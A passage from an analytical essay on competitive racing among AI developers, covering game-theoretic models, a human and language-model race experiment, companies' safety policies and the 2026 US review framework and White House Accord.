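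Qi's formulas can also be applied to a promise by one developer alone, a case Qi doesn't discuss. Suppose that one of two developers credibly promises not to release before 2.40, and that α is 60%. Its rival no longer risks coming second by waiting, so it releases just before 2.40, with a model quality of 0.91 instead of 0.51. The careful developer gets 40% of the market and earns 0.29, exactly what it would have earned in the race. Its promise removes nearly all the haste, although the rival gets most of the gain.

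The promise fails if there is a third developer. The two that made no promise still race each other, and the first of them releases at 0.28, as it would have without the promise. The result also depends on the rival believing the promise, which is hard to achieve when the company making it can change its own policy.

The models differ more in the number of competitors they assume than in their assumptions about human motives. One careful company can make a race between two less intense, but it has much less effect when several others are close behind. Today's market looks more like the crowded case, with several strong American developers and Chinese ones only months behind.

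### Whether openness slows the race

Gan concludes, unexpectedly, that developers would all slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings about capability immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance them all together, so each would take into account the full danger of its own work.

Qi predicts the opposite when a single slower developer gives its model away. That developer earns nothing directly from the model, but customers find it easier to switch, which makes the leader's position less valuable. The leader expects this and releases sooner to earn what it can beforehand.

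The two predictions concern different kinds of openness. In Gan's model, all developers share their research immediately, while in Qi's, the trailing developer publishes one finished product and the leader keeps its work private. Today's open-weight releases look much more like Qi's case. Gan also acknowledges that developers would regain some reason to race if they published late or withheld part of their research, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

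The models also differ on the effect of openness about each developer's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness makes the race more dangerous because teams choose once and can use the information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier because developers can keep adjusting their speed, so they can check that a rival has slowed down and respond if it hasn't.

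Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can stop but never restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If news travels slowly enough, both may race on until disaster. But when each developer is only fairly confident that its rival is willing to stop at all, somewhat faster news can make things worse. Each then loses little by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news travels faster still.

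## Race experiments and the developers' own commitments

In most racing models, developers take fewer precautions when a rival might beat them. Two studies from 2026 tested this in a simple game, one with people and one with language models. In their own policies and in agreements they signed that year, developers have said how they will respond to a less careful rival.

### A race between two people

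Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the game. The others dropped out, ran out of time, failed a test on the rules or never got a partner. Each player ran a company in a race against one other player's. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately.

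| Points per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied got 50 each. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept its points from each round.

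Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Allowing for the risk of a setback, that player earns about 109 points on average when the maximum risk is 10%, 103 when it is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, so players in every group had an incentive to choose Unsafe once.

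This may be why both of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. They also expected people who took more risks in separate gambles to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its players chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions both support the one given here.

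In the main analysis, the most consistent pattern was that people copied their rivals. For example, a player in a level race who chose Safe in the last round might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the main estimate raises that chance to about 65%. A second analysis, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, raises it to about 57%, and that increase just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

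The experiment offers less support for the claim in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step ahead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those in front were if anything more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who prefer Unsafe get ahead by choosing it, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han call these results exploratory and warn against interpreting them causally. The experiment is reasonable evidence that haste spreads from one competitor to another, but weak evidence that the one who is behind starts it.

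### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's two models 22% and 33%, and Google's three between 73% and 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but its sequences of moves had a different mix of patterns. People differed from one another much more than players running on the same model did.

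Neither people nor models behaved as the theory predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, successful strategies spread by imitation. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of its main setting, players choose Unsafe about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%. Real players showed no such drop between 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to real players' choices only by assuming that players respond weakly to payoffs.

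Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. Companies run by GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when they were in the lead and 33% when they were last, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when one sentence in the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often than companies in last place, 63% of the time compared with 50%.

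It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison are mostly much stronger and may do better. Even so, the results are a poor guide to how people would behave, and an even poorer guide to how companies would behave.

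### From players to companies

The game with people can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone, because everyone in it had a rival. The prize was also about eleven times what a player could earn from nine rounds of mutual safety, and the loser got none of it. The rules therefore assume that losing the race means losing the market. The experiment can test how people act under that assumption, but it can't help an executive at an AI developer decide whether the assumption is true.

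Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the shortcuts, whereas an accident with a powerful model could hurt customers, strangers and rival developers. Some people who chose Unsafe might have hesitated if they had been endangering others. A company, however, may hesitate less than a person would, because no single employee feels responsible.

Players' copying of each other seems the result most likely to carry over to developers, since people do the same in many other repeated games. If it does, developers should copy their rivals' restraint as well as their haste, provided they can see it. Players in the game saw each other's choices after every round, but a developer often can't tell whether a rival spent two weeks or four months on testing.

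### What developers promise to do about rivals

Three leading developers have written policies that allow for less careful competitors. OpenAI did so in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing models with dangerous abilities. The policy covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer develops or releases a system with such abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it meets four conditions:

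1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that safeguards prevent less harm once the same ability is available elsewhere, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model. The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work fairly well against a rival that sells a closed model with somewhat looser filters. It would do little if the rival published its weights, because users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, and almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. The second condition would then be nearly the only real limit on OpenAI, and OpenAI itself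 decides whether it has met that condition.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In a 2024 revision, it allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Under the February version, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead, but it made no such promise if it was level or behind.

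A promise to delay only while in the lead is the easiest kind of delay to promise, because a leader risks less by waiting. The promise no longer applies if rivals catch up. But Anthropic may be more likely to keep it than a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do, which few people in the industry believed by 2026.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they might protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others followed.

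OpenAI's argument for loosening safeguards is about how much harm they still prevent, and Anthropic's is about its influence over how the technology develops. None of the three policies cites lost customers as a reason. But influence costs money, so a developer worried about its revenue can use Anthropic's reasoning to justify loosening safeguards. Under all three policies, one careless release could also loosen several developers' commitments at once.

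Anthropic had to describe these tensions to investors in its October 2026 prospectus, which lists human extinction among the risks of its business. Companies list risks partly as a legal precaution, because shareholders can sue over a danger that was left out, so the list shows little about how likely Anthropic thinks each one is. The prospectus is more informative about strategy, but it didn't bind the company. Mowshowitz read it as ruling out slowing down alone, but Anthropic slowed down alone a month later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against shareholders' profits, which gives it more room for such decisions than an ordinary company has.

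OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can follow a written policy under competition. OpenAI slowed down although its main rival did not. It doesn't seem to have relied on its clause about rivals, which would have been hard to apply to Anthropic because Anthropic has strong safeguards of its own. However, the pause was short, and OpenAI had a good model on sale throughout. OpenAI might not follow its policy through a six-month delay with nothing new to sell.

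### Attempts to make care common to all

A careful developer would lose nothing to its rivals by waiting if every developer had to wait equally long. Between May and September 2026, developers and officials made four attempts at common arrangements, none of which includes a Chinese developer.

| Attempt | Who takes part | What it involves | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Google, Microsoft and xAI | Early access for government testers | Indirect, since testing comes before release |
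| Order and review framework, June to August | Developers of the most advanced models, if they choose | 30 days of access before release | Up to 30 days |
| Pacing proposals, September | Nobody yet | Slower development, and tools to make that possible | None directly |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |

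The May agreements let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess the three companies' models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements with the center in 2024, when it had a different name. Such testing can reveal dangers that a developer missed, and it need not delay a release if the government and the company test at the same time.

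### Thirty days of review

On 2 June President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says he postponed signing the stricter version after objections from industry, including David Sacks. Trump had scrapped his predecessor's rules for advanced models soon after taking office in 2025. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum four days later as marking a more cautious approach.

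Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, so a 90-day wait could use up all of a closed developer's exclusive sales period, and a 30-day wait a third of it. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent some of those days on its own tests anyway.

Officials then had to turn the order into a working procedure. On 4 August they met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review models before launch, and did not plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that small AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition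 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The framework is officially voluntary, but in June the government had shown that it could force a model off the market within hours, and a developer may well prefer a 30-day review to the risk of an unplanned suspension. That pressure makes the framework more effective at holding American developers to the same delay, but it also makes it more worrying that outsiders can't read the rules.

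According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If that threshold rises as models improve, the review applies only to the leaders, and a developer three months behind can release freely. If the threshold stays at the level of August 2026, developers of open-weight models could come under the framework by the end of the year. An American developer could then face a review that a Chinese developer with an equally good model can ignore.

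### Pacing and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI's capabilities until safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown, presumably including ways to check that rivals have slowed down. The letter is not binding, and it has no direct effect on release dates because a developer can slow its research and still sell every model as soon as it is ready.

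On 29 September the heads of six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

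Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The accord sets no penalties or deadlines.

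The agreement also includes nothing about speed, although leaders at four of the six signatories had just spoken in favor of pacing. The other two were Meta and Nvidia, which sells chips to the rest and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down. The administration's preference for self-policing may have mattered more. Whatever the reason, developers who had said they would slow down if others did were in the same room and did not agree to do so.

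Gan notes that companies don't have to publish the audit results. Rivals and customers therefore can't easily reward a developer that does well. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, which would make the checks compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

A private agreement on speed might also be illegal. Gan points out that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, even though they deal only with safety standards. US officials usually judge joint work on standards by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Gan's argument supports treating a pact on safety or the pace of research differently from one on prices or output. A pact on release dates would be harder to defend, because it would keep finished products from customers. But a company worried about market share most needs its rivals to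 agree on release dates, so the companies would probably need the government to set the dates or approve the agreement.

### The developers outside

Chinese companies are the most important outsiders, because they make the best open-weight models and are only months behind. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the developers that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to identify dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model reached them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar voluntary commitments in China. These promises weren't meant to prevent releases like that of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published while Fable 5 was off the market.

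China's government has signaled interest in common rules. In a 2026 speech, Xi called for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI and for a global framework based on consensus, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, collected such statements to show that China would cooperate, so its selection probably favors that conclusion. Xi's speech also doesn't bind Chinese companies. The US government has shown less interest. Days after signing the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

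The US government could still regulate Chinese models indirectly, through the American companies that host them. Many businesses use open-weight models through these hosts because they don't want to run the hardware themselves. Regulating the hosts would slow the spread of a dangerous model among ordinary customers. It wouldn't stop anyone who had already downloaded the weights, and the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most likely to download the weights.

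### Whether common rules protect incumbents

Critics of pacing argue that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies, partly because compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If auditors, monitoring staff and a board committee cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Rules also tend to reflect the views of whoever helps write them, and in 2026 the largest companies discussed an unpublished framework with officials while a competitor drafted the industry's accord.

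The dispute over open weights gives the critics another argument. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter in July defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which earn their money from closed models, did not sign. The three may sincerely believe that open weights are dangerous, but restricting such models would also remove their cheapest competitors. Nvidia and Microsoft have commercial reasons to support open weights, since free models increase demand for chips and cloud computing.

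Supporters of common rules can reply that the arrangements of 2026 put the burden on the leaders. The accord doesn't bind startups that haven't signed it, and the Center for American Progress describes the review framework as applying only to the most advanced models. Amodei has also delayed his own company's training, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted protection from competitors. And if a model can find flaws in most computer systems, its developer's commercial motives don't make it any safer to release without checks.

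The reply is fairly convincing for the accord and less so for the framework. A small company can't know whether it will need a review, how long one will take or what the government will test, while its larger rivals were present when officials discussed the framework. Publishing the rules would fix much of this with little downside, although some details of how officials test for hacking skills might have to stay secret.

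The worry that rules protect incumbents conflicts with the worry that incumbents will lose the market to less careful rivals. A rule that slows only the leading American developers doesn't protect them, because it gives everyone else time to catch up. Extending the rule to smaller developers and published weights would stop careless rivals from taking the leaders' customers, but it would also protect the leaders from careful rivals.
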